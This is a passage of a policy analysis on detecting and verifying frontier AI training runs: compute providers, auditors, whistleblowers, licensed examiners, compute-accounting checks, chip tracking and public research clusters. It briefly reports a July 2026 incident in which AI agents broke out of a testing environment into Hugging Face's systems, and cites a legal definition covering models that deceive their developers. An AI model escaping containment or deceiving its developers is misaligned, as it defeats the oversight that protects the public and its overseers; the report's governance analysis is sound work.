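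*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements for government bodies that receive reports from developers: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. Kolt and colleagues expect that building this combination will take significant time and talent. They also suggest splitting the work, so that a cybersecurity agency receives information about hacking abilities and a biosecurity agency receives information about biological ones. This would help with the shortage of skill, but not with finding developers that don't report to anyone.

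### Compute providers

The company renting out the 100,000 chips would know about the customer before training began, because it has to agree to supply them. It also has to measure their use to bill the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using compute providers as intermediaries between developers and regulators, and describes four capacities they could bring to this role.

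Providers can secure the data centre and its networks against theft of model weights. They can record who used how much computing power, which helps investigators trace a model after an incident. They can verify a customer's identity and some facts about its work, such as whether a declared run stayed below a threshold. They can also enforce rules by limiting or cutting off a customer's access to the chips. In the example, record keeping and verification would expose the run, and enforcement could stop it within hours. Security does little to find an unregistered developer, but it still matters because stopping the run achieves less if someone has already copied the weights.

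Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data they already hold to tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer users) and to estimate the total compute used. The next section discusses how reliable such estimates are and how a customer might defeat them. Providers cannot currently check what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

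Compute providers could monitor their customers under a know-your-customer rule like the one for banks, which must know who their customers are, keep records and act on suspicious transfers. The rule would require a provider to establish who is ordering a large amount of computing power and, above some threshold, to tell the government. Few companies can host a frontier training run, so regulators would have few firms to supervise, and most cloud customers would fall well below the threshold.

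New York's published list would make one such check very easy. Before providing the chips, a provider could look up the customer and ask any developer not on the list to explain in writing why it need not register. The EU's list is less useful for this because it names models that pose systemic risk, and a model still in training may not be on it yet. In the EU, a provider could ask for a copy of the notification instead.

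No such duty applies to the example company's provider under the RAISE Act. At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Department of Commerce proposed a rule for this in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the order was revoked. The department could still revive the identity checks, because they also had a basis in an order that Trump signed in January 2021. For now, no general federal rule appears to require a US cloud company to identify the customer behind a large training run or to report the run.

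Even the lapsed proposal would have missed the software company, because it covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers at frontier scale. Without such a rule, the provider could still ask questions or suspend the account if its contract allowed that, but the account is worth about $420 million to the provider, which gives it a strong financial reason not to.

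A larger gap is that several leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to chips that a company uses itself, so that no company could avoid them by calling the use internal. This is sensible as law, but the developer would be reporting on itself. I therefore think compute providers are the best early warning for runs on rented chips but a weak check on firms that own theirs.

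### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Private auditors can examine a developer's plans, safety tests, internal messages and other records that a cloud company never sees. They get access through a contract, a law that requires the developer to hire them, or both.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their safety protocols every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text dropped this requirement. A large developer must still explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but it could comply by truthfully reporting that they did very little.

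Illinois requires audits under SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. California has considered two bills that concern the auditors themselves. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have allowed the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol in a registry run by a state agency, which would also take reports of their misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

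An auditor would not catch the software company in the example, because a firm that ignores the register has probably not hired an auditor. Audits are more useful against a developer that has registered but hides a particular run, since somebody has to pay for the chips and the auditor can ask to see the invoices. However, an 87-day run can start and finish between two annual visits. An auditor that finds a problem can refuse to give the company a clean report, but it needs a regulator to act on the refusal.

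An evaluator who works inside the laboratory could notice much sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Depending on the terms, these evaluators could attend planning meetings and learn of a run weeks before it started. Outsiders rarely get this much access. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, described to Fox-Sowell the outside review that followed a July 2026 incident, in which a swarm of AI agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He said the researchers had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review.

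The weakness of the pledges is that the host grants the access and can withdraw it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also places inspectors at power plants, but it employs them itself, and a plant's operator cannot remove them. If evaluators at an AI laboratory are barred by contract from reporting an unregistered run to outsiders such as DIGIT, they are advisers to the company rather than monitors.

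Embedded evaluators would also miss the example company, which has made no pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the developers that New York already expects to register. The evaluators could usefully discover that either of them was understating something, but they would not find a developer that nobody had thought to watch.

### Rival developers

Rival developers have a motive to complain and the skill to recognise a large training run, but they seldom have evidence of one. They may hear that a competitor has hired specialists or reserved many chips, and after release they can test the model and guess how much compute was used to train it. During the 87 days, they would have little evidence beyond rumours.

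Formal information sharing between developers would do little to change this. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information about dangerous capabilities, accidents, near misses and safeguards, but only with developers that do the same. Details of current and planned training runs, including compute, would go only to government, for the good reason that they are commercially sensitive. A developer that had not registered anywhere would presumably not contribute either, and the others could not infer from its absence what it was training.

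A rival that suspects a breach can only report it. The EU has a complaints channel for "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. The complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies, and give reasons for the complaint, with evidence where it can. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the channel covers Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which would leave out the duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission of a very large model. A competitor that doesn't use the model would not qualify in any case, and nobody would qualify while the model was still in training and had no customers.

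### Whistleblowers and the public

The example company's own engineers would know about the run before anyone outside, including its chip supplier. They could also explain it, so an employee with documents is a better source than a meter reading. An employee cannot compel the company to act, so the value of a tip depends on whether it reaches an office with that power.

People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the EU's whistleblower tool to report anonymously to the AI Office through a secure inbox, follow the case and answer questions. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. A separate complaints tool is open to the public, but complainants must identify themselves, and Help Net Security notes that it excludes the duties specific to general-purpose models. The whistleblower tool is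 therefore the only one of the EU's three channels that is clearly suited to reporting an unregistered training run.

In New York, Attorney General Letitia James invited AI workers in September 2026 to report dangerous or illegal conduct through her office's confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists laws she could use, including the RAISE Act, a state data-security law and the federal statute against computer hacking. Sending a tip to her office is better than sending it to DIGIT because she can subpoena the company's records.

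The final RAISE Act has no clause against retaliation, although the version that Jones Walker describes had one. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law does protect private employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law. Reporting is still risky, and Snyder told Fox-Sowell that employees who raise concerns sometimes damage their careers by doing so. A small team can also keep a violation secret, and a regulator can't schedule tips the way it schedules inspections.

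Members of the public can report critical safety incidents directly to DIGIT, but the act defines these narrowly. An incident must involve death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Starting a run without registering does not qualify. DIGIT must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. Private citizens also cannot sue under the act. Someone who hears about the example company's run would do better to write to the attorney general or a journalist.

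### Government staff or licensed examiners

The engineers and the compute provider would notice the example run first, and neither has to tell anyone. New York could require the provider to report such runs. Deciding who should examine developers once the state knows about them is harder.

Proponents of government monitoring first argue that the information is sensitive. McKernon and colleagues want a government-run registry, and Kolt and colleagues would share the details of training runs only with government. Kolt and colleagues also compare AI with aviation, where regulators can conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technologies, and with finance, where they get privileged access to new products. They argue that officials need to see how a technology works to decide what the rules should target. An agency that hires its own examiners also keeps what they learn, which matters if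 the registry becomes the basis for stricter rules, as McKernon and colleagues hope.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and one of Kolt's co-authors, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for private monitors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They say that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical requirements, and that self-regulation fails to hold companies to those demands. They propose that the government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. They expect competition to push those regulators to invent better methods of oversight.

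The RAISE Act 2.0 takes a similar approach, with state-licensed "frontier examiners" who would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Snyder supports it because he wants examiners to have the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that they can question claims without "companies being able to run circles around them". He also presents the examiners as a role for the state, since regulators now know mostly what companies volunteer and what employees leak, and the examiners would change that.

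The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government can hire well enough to use its authority, and less about who should have that authority. Snyder's worry is reasonable because DIGIT is only beginning to build a staff, and licensed examiners could probably start work sooner than a public inspectorate of the same quality. But examiners can only inspect developers that the state knows about, so the search for developers that should have registered but haven't has to stay with officials who can receive reports from every cloud company and issue a subpoena when a report looks odd.

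Under licensing, the state must also judge whether an examiner did the job properly before it renews or withdraws the examiner's licence. Lawyers could check that a report arrived on time and covered every heading. But DIGIT would need at least a few people who could have done the examination themselves to recognise when a thorough-looking report had missed a training run.

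## How a declaration of training compute can be checked

An examiner can estimate the compute used to train a model from the model itself or from the hardware that trained it. The two estimates use different records, so a developer that wants to understate its compute has to falsify both sets and keep them consistent. Third parties also hold some of the evidence, such as a cloud provider's invoices, a utility's electricity meter readings and a chipmaker's sales records.

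Regulators have made little use of technical checks so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and found that all three relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm a figure or to find an unreported training run.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

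The calculation from the model uses the rule of thumb mentioned earlier:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

During training, processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one to multiply and one to add. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. This count applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the parameters used are counted. A dense model with 800 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13) operations, or about 10^26.

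The calculation from the hardware is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each and 40 per cent utilisation perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

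If the developer of the 800-billion-parameter model rented those chips for 29 days, the two figures match. If it rented them for 58 days, the examiner has another 10^26 operations to explain. The explanation may be innocent, such as a failed run that was restarted or a series of smaller experiments. Whether such work counts towards the total depends on the accounting rules. Casper and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, propose seven principles for those rules but concede that technical ambiguities leave loopholes.

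Utilisation is the hardest quantity to check from outside. An invoice for 100,000 chips over 29 days shows about 69 million chip-hours. If the examiner knows only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, the run used between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 operations, and the examiner cannot tell from the invoice whether it passed New York's threshold. For the software company's 87-day run, the same uncertainty gives a range of 2.25 × 10^26 to 3.75 × 10^26, so the invoice alone is enough to show that the run passed the threshold. To reach the 10 per cent accuracy that McKernon and colleagues want, the examiner would need the developer's training logs, which record how many tokens the chips processed each second.

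An invoice can also show that a developer did not reach 10^26 operations. Chips can't exceed their peak speed, so fewer than about 28 million hours on these chips would not be enough. The declaration needs to state the number format, because AI chips commonly run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, which would halve that limit. The type of operation matters too. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), note that the US executive order counted operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not have avoided the order by switching from one to the other.

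### Provider logs and electricity meters

Cloud providers' billing and maintenance records cover chip-hours, chip type, the network linking the chips and power draw. Ansari rates these records as usable now. He also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the software company's provider had set a warning at 28 million chip-hours, the count would have reached it on the twelfth day, when the run had used about 4 × 10^25 operations. That would have left time to ask questions before the run passed 10^26.

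A company can use an enormous number of chip-hours serving a popular chatbot without training anything, so chip-hours alone don't show what the chips were doing. Researchers have therefore built classifiers, programs that try to recognise training from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processors are. With data from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, such classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures.

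That result is encouraging, but it comes from users who had no reason to disguise their work. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who do. Heim and colleagues also list resistance to evasion among the technical problems still to solve. A provider could reasonably use a classifier today to decide which customers to question, but a regulator should be cautious about fining anyone based on its results.

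Electricity use is harder to hide from outsiders, at least for very large runs. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. If each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster draws 140 megawatts, more than 900 times as much. The utility would know about a customer of that size, and infrared imaging can detect the heat from an undeclared data centre.

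A power meter shows how hard the machines are working, but not what they are working on. Climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can also keep a large computing centre busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Until someone does one, power readings are good evidence that a large facility exists but weak evidence of what it is for.

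### Chip records and smuggling

Ownership records give the examiner an upper limit on how much computing a developer could have done. A company that declares a cluster of 20,000 chips but bought 100,000 should be able to say where the other 80,000 are. The usual proposal is a registry that would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from factory to destruction. This is more practical for AI chips than for most electronics because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips at the required level of precision. Ansari rates such a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

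The revoked executive order would have provided part of this information. Its reporting duty applied to clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and a fast enough network between the machines. The example cluster's peak speed is exactly 10^20. For now, a regulator that wants to know who owns the chips must rely on sales records, customs data and whatever the owners disclose.

Smuggling shows how incomplete those records are. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and published figures for how much hardware has got through vary widely. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia processors through South-East Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs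 in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the purchases do not prove that hardware was smuggled.

Assuming each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, $13.4 million would buy 335 chips and $4.6 billion would buy 115,000. For a frontier developer, 335 chips is a trivial number, while 115,000 is more than enough to fill the example cluster.

Officials' figures are nearer the upper end. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. These are allegations and totals for known cases, not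 estimates of how many chips are missing. A chip registry that started today would miss an unknown number of chips.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear closer. Servers in several places can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

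Ansari rated this kind of tracking as near-term in April 2026, but commercial practice has since moved faster than that rating suggests. Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software generally available in May. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, and on the newest chips the system also confirms cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Martin, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), reports the announcement as part of a wider compliance programme.

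Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 processors, about as many as the example cluster contains. The company also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet voted on that bill, so the act was not yet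 law.

The bill became looser as it moved through Congress. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks, while a June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give it one year. The department could also choose among methods. An earlier draft at the House Rules Committee lists regular audits at the customer's site, certificates from a US company that it still controls the chips, and location signals from the chips themselves.

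*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, raises a sensible objection to the bill's audits. The committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can move the chips. The text also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. That record would be a chip registry, and it is the part of the bill most useful for checking declarations.

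In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on its own customers is better evidence that basic tracking works, but it doesn't show that the software would work against an owner who tried to fool it.

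The act would help New York's register only indirectly. It covers exported chips, so it would not apply to a cluster in Texas. Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or what it is computing, since a customer can rent it from another country. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and check that licence before the chip could connect. That would make a hardware registry much more like a register of training runs.

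### Measuring compute on the chip

A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be the most direct check on a declaration of training compute, but nobody has built a working one for this purpose. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest place to start but the weakest protection against someone determined to cheat.

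One proposed alternative would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and would stop the chip when it ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have room for the circuits that protect against physical attack. Another proposal puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect, but no published work shows how much this would slow the chip down.

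Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, expect such mechanisms to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if chipmakers had started in April 2026, regulators could not have relied on the mechanisms before late 2031, and perhaps not before 2034.

Other methods would let a developer prove facts about a run without revealing the model. Secure areas inside some chips can certify what software is running, but Ansari reports that current versions do not support work across many AI chips, so they cannot be used for a frontier training run. In "proof of learning", the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with a record of the data it used. A verifier then repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that the results match the saved copies. Researchers have not yet produced a version that is both secure and efficient at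 the scale of a frontier run.

Those most likely to cheat a national register are companies that want to avoid a cost. Ansari expects such companies to tamper with software or rearrange their work rather than cut chips open. Existing protections such as signed firmware can deal with much of this, so a national register doesn't need hardware that can withstand a foreign intelligence service. Checks between rival states would have to meet a higher standard.

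The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish and how Ansari rated it in April 2026.

| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider billing and usage records | Chip-hours, and so a range for compute | Usable now |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like training | Usable now if customers cooperate; otherwise near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large facility is working hard | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
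| Physical inspection | How many chips are on site, and of what kind | Usable now |
| Customs and trade data | Unexplained movements of chips | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Secure-hardware certificates | Particular facts about a job | Needs research and development |
| Proof of learning | Whether the declared run produced the model | Needs research and development |
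| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research and development |

### Accurate entries that mislead

Even correct records can mislead a regulator about how much compute was used to train a model. If a developer divides a training run between several providers, each provider's log is accurate but covers only part of the run. The regulator can learn the total only if somebody collects the logs and adds them up.

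In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller model that keeps much of its ability. The smaller model's own training compute may be well below the threshold. New York's register should still include the developer if it meets the revenue test, because the duty applies to developing the teacher. However, the register that McKernon and colleagues propose would miss a teacher that the developer kept in-house.

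Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so it barely changes the total even when it changes what the model can do. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute at inference, for instance by producing many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code all ignored inference compute. He suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in another that uses more compute on each answer. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but a difference that large would take a model from well above the EU's threshold to well below it.

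Measuring compute more accurately can't solve this problem, because the declared figure would be true. Pistillo and colleagues sensibly suggest treating the threshold as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is. The regulator would still need an accurate count of compute, along with tests of what the model can do and some way to require a review of a model that the filter missed.

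### Whether a developer could hide a large run

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring frontier developers to obtain government approval before training and release. It puts the cost of a frontier model at about a hundred million dollars and growing, so regulators would have few models to deal with. The size of the investment also suggests that a large training run would be hard to conceal, since somebody must supply the chips, the building and the electricity.

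The reasoning works well against a newcomer. A company that built the example cluster from nothing would need about $4 billion of hardware at the assumed price and 140 megawatts of power, which its suppliers, utility and neighbours would notice. Renting the cluster for 29 days would cost about $140 million, but the provider would have the records.

Outside observation works much less well against a company that already runs enormous data centres. With a million chips at the same speed and utilisation, a developer could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days, or use a tenth of its chips for a month while the rest served customers. Outsiders would see the same buildings and much the same electricity use whether or not the run took place, so the company could fairly easily hide the run from anyone without access to its logs.

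Large hardware purchases can also remain unexplained for a long time. US and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted that his company had "counted every one" of the processors in its deployments.

Training across scattered sites could eventually weaken the argument further. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These projects are far below New York's threshold of 10^26 operations. By the six-operations rule, a model of that size would need 1.7 × 10^15 tokens to reach it, about 80 times as many as in the 800-billion-parameter example. Ansari says it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models.

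The size of a large training run makes it easy to list the places where one could happen, but the regulator still has to find out which operators are breaking the rules. *Certified Safe* makes better tracking and detection of compute one of its three urgent recommendations, which would be unnecessary if size alone exposed every large run.

### Why an alarm is not proof

Suppose a regulator monitors 200 large computing sites, and two of them are hiding a training run. Its power-monitoring system catches 90 per cent of violators and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of honest sites. These rates are assumed, since nobody has published reliable ones for such systems, but they would be fairly good.

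On average, the system correctly flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 sites. It also flags 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 honest ones. The share of alarms that are true is therefore:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9) = 0.15

Only about 15 per cent of the system's alarms are correct, even though it detects nine violators in ten. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites, and because honest sites far outnumber violators, these false alarms make up most of the total. Detecting every violator would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise that share to almost half.

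The system is still worth having because it narrows 200 sites to about 12, few enough for a small office to examine. But a regulator that fined every flagged site would punish about ten honest companies along with two violators. An alarm therefore justifies a request for invoices and training logs, and perhaps a visit.

A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of true alarms to about 77 per cent if its errors were independent of the first check's. Power draw and network traffic would be a poor pair because a large climate simulation can raise both and cause two false alarms. Training logs are a better second check, since a site that spent the month on climate research can produce the simulation's output, and a developer that trained a model has to explain where the weights came from.

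## Monitoring the users of shared compute and licensed models

The operator of a shared cluster already holds much of the evidence that a regulator would have to demand from a private data centre. It knows who its users are, what they promised to do and how long each job ran, but it knows much less about what each job computed. By contrast, developers that give selected customers access to a restricted model can read each request but may know little about the person who wrote it.

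### How public clusters admit their users

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers and teachers access to computers, datasets and AI models contributed by public bodies and companies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the scheme. Its pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pilot admits users. Applicants send a proposal of under three pages, with a calculation of the computing time they need and the names of everyone on the team, including students. At least two reviewers assess it. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources then matches successful projects to machines. Users have 12 months to finish, must report on their progress and must make their results openly available. The NAIRR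 website names each project's leader. Applicants also need an institutional email address, according to *NAIRR Program*, a call for proposals from Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility (ALCF).

The calculation helps with monitoring later because it gives the operator a figure to compare with metered use. In one of Dahan and colleagues' examples, 150 students each need a graphics processor (GPU) for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours in all. If that course used 3,000 GPU-hours in its first weekend, the operator would have good reason to call the teacher.

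The European Union pools supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The Joint Undertaking manages 35 to 50 per cent of its machines' capacity, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, and national centres operate the machines. Researchers from universities, public bodies and industry apply through open calls. They currently pay nothing but must submit a report after their allocation ends.

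EuroHPC has offered quicker access routes for AI work since April 2025. A presentation by Stoehr lists a "playground" track for small jobs, a fast lane for requests below 50,000 GPU-hours and a large-scale track for requests above that. It gives a target of 2 to 10 days for access.

50,000 GPU-hours on the chips used in the earlier examples, at 40 per cent utilisation, amount to about 7 × 10^22 operations. That is roughly 1/1,400 of New York's threshold, but it is close to the 10^23 operations at which McKernon and colleagues would register models that work mainly with data from high-risk fields such as biology.

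NAIRR's machines are in a similar position. The federally supported ones that Dahan and colleagues list have a total of 1,360 H100-generation chips, which together would need almost six years to perform 10^26 operations. The 608 in Vista, a University of Texas machine, could perform 10^23 operations in about five days.

A public cluster is therefore an unlikely place to train an unregistered frontier model, but a plausible place to train a specialised one that could be dangerous, so a project's subject matters more than its size. NAIRR's reviewers judge research proposals on their fit with the programme, readiness, feasibility, need, the team's experience and the resource estimate. None of these criteria concerns whether the finished model could help someone do harm.

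### Meters, warnings and suspensions

ACCESS, an NSF programme, allocates time on many US academic machines, including some in the NAIRR pilot. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) allows each person only one ID and requires them to accept the rules again every 12 months. Users may not share accounts, work outside their approved project or use the machines for financial gain. The project leader vouches for the identity of everyone on the project and must remove people who leave.

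The organisation that granted access, the project leader and the centre that runs the machine may each "regulate, suspend or terminate your access". The project leader probably knows most about what a student's jobs are for, but suspending the student also delays the leader's own research.

EuroHPC's machines have their own local rules. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) sets out the rules for Discoverer, a supercomputer in Sofia. They ban cryptocurrency mining, weapons work, reselling access and any job unrelated to the approved proposal. Staff monitor usage, security events and network traffic, and may read the traffic's content where they can justify it. They do not routinely inspect users' datasets.

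Discoverer also lets users monitor one another. Anyone with an account can see how much time each project has used, so a researcher waiting in the queue can see who has used the most. This comes close to Ostrom's principle that users should do the monitoring. The centre never reassigns a user's identification number, so old logs don't point to the wrong person. However, it may delete the records of individual jobs six months after a project ends, so an investigator who starts later may not find them.

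The penalties range from a written warning to permanent exclusion, with cancelled jobs, a smaller allocation and temporary suspension in between. Staff can act without notice when they need to protect the system. The centre records confirmed misuse and may consider it when the same project leader or group applies again. Leaving much of an allocation unused without a good reason also counts as misuse, presumably because somebody else could have used the time.

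Other centres give users less warning. Empire AI, the New York research consortium that the RAISE Act exempts, may suspend or terminate access "at any time without notice" for breaches of its terms. Users whose allocations have run out get about three months in a low-priority queue before Empire AI closes their accounts, which leaves fewer forgotten accounts to steal. In France, CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025) reserves the right to ban any user who breaks the rules.

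REANNZ, which operates New Zealand's research computing service, may share usage records with a user's host institution under its *Acceptable Use Policy*. If the host is a university, it can discipline its staff in ways that a computing centre cannot. REANNZ may also suspend access and discuss the matter with the project's owner.

The *Inappropriate Use Policy* of NLR, a US national laboratory, is gentler. It applies the term "inappropriate use" only to people who knowingly break the rules and disregard earlier warnings. This suits a student who fills a shared disk by accident. On its own, it would be a poor rule for someone who copies another team's model weights, because a first offence could never meet the definition.

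### The bitcoin case of 2014

In 2014 NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin, which means running calculations that earn new units of the currency. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of NSF-funded computing time and obtained bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

The researcher claimed to have been testing the machines, but both universities investigated and concluded that nobody had authorised the work. They also found that the researcher had logged in remotely and may have tried to conceal it, in one case by connecting through a mirror site in Europe. The researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and on the inspector general's recommendation, NSF suspended the researcher from awards across the federal government. The same year, Harvard University found someone mining dogecoin, another cryptocurrency,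 on its research cluster and barred the person permanently.

The researcher in the NSF case used at least $15 of computing for every dollar of bitcoin mined. Mining would have lost money for anyone paying for the machines, but the researcher used them for free. Free computing therefore needs monitoring, even for misuse that would make no commercial sense to a paying user.

Mining was also fairly easy to prove, because it had no place in the approved research. Misuse would be harder to prove if a biologist with permission to train a model on the structures of harmless proteins trained it on data about dangerous viruses instead. The software, running time and power use could all be much the same. Only the dataset would differ, and Discoverer's staff inspect datasets only when the law, an audit right or a substantiated security concern requires it. The project's final report would arrive after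 the model had already been trained.

NAIRR will soon have a permanent organisation that could deal with this. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, according to SDSC (2026). NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) requires the centre to set security requirements for users and to propose, within a year, how it would manage allocations. The centre could add a question about dangerous uses to the application form with little effort. It will not run the research machines, though, so the detailed logs will probably stay with each site.

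The new centre must also set up a forum whose users elect its chair and board. The forum will share advice and pass on feedback, but NSF does not give it a vote on the rules, so administrators would still decide who is eligible and what each user gets. Garrido-Merchán sees this as the gap between NAIRR and a commons that its users govern.

### Named users of restricted models

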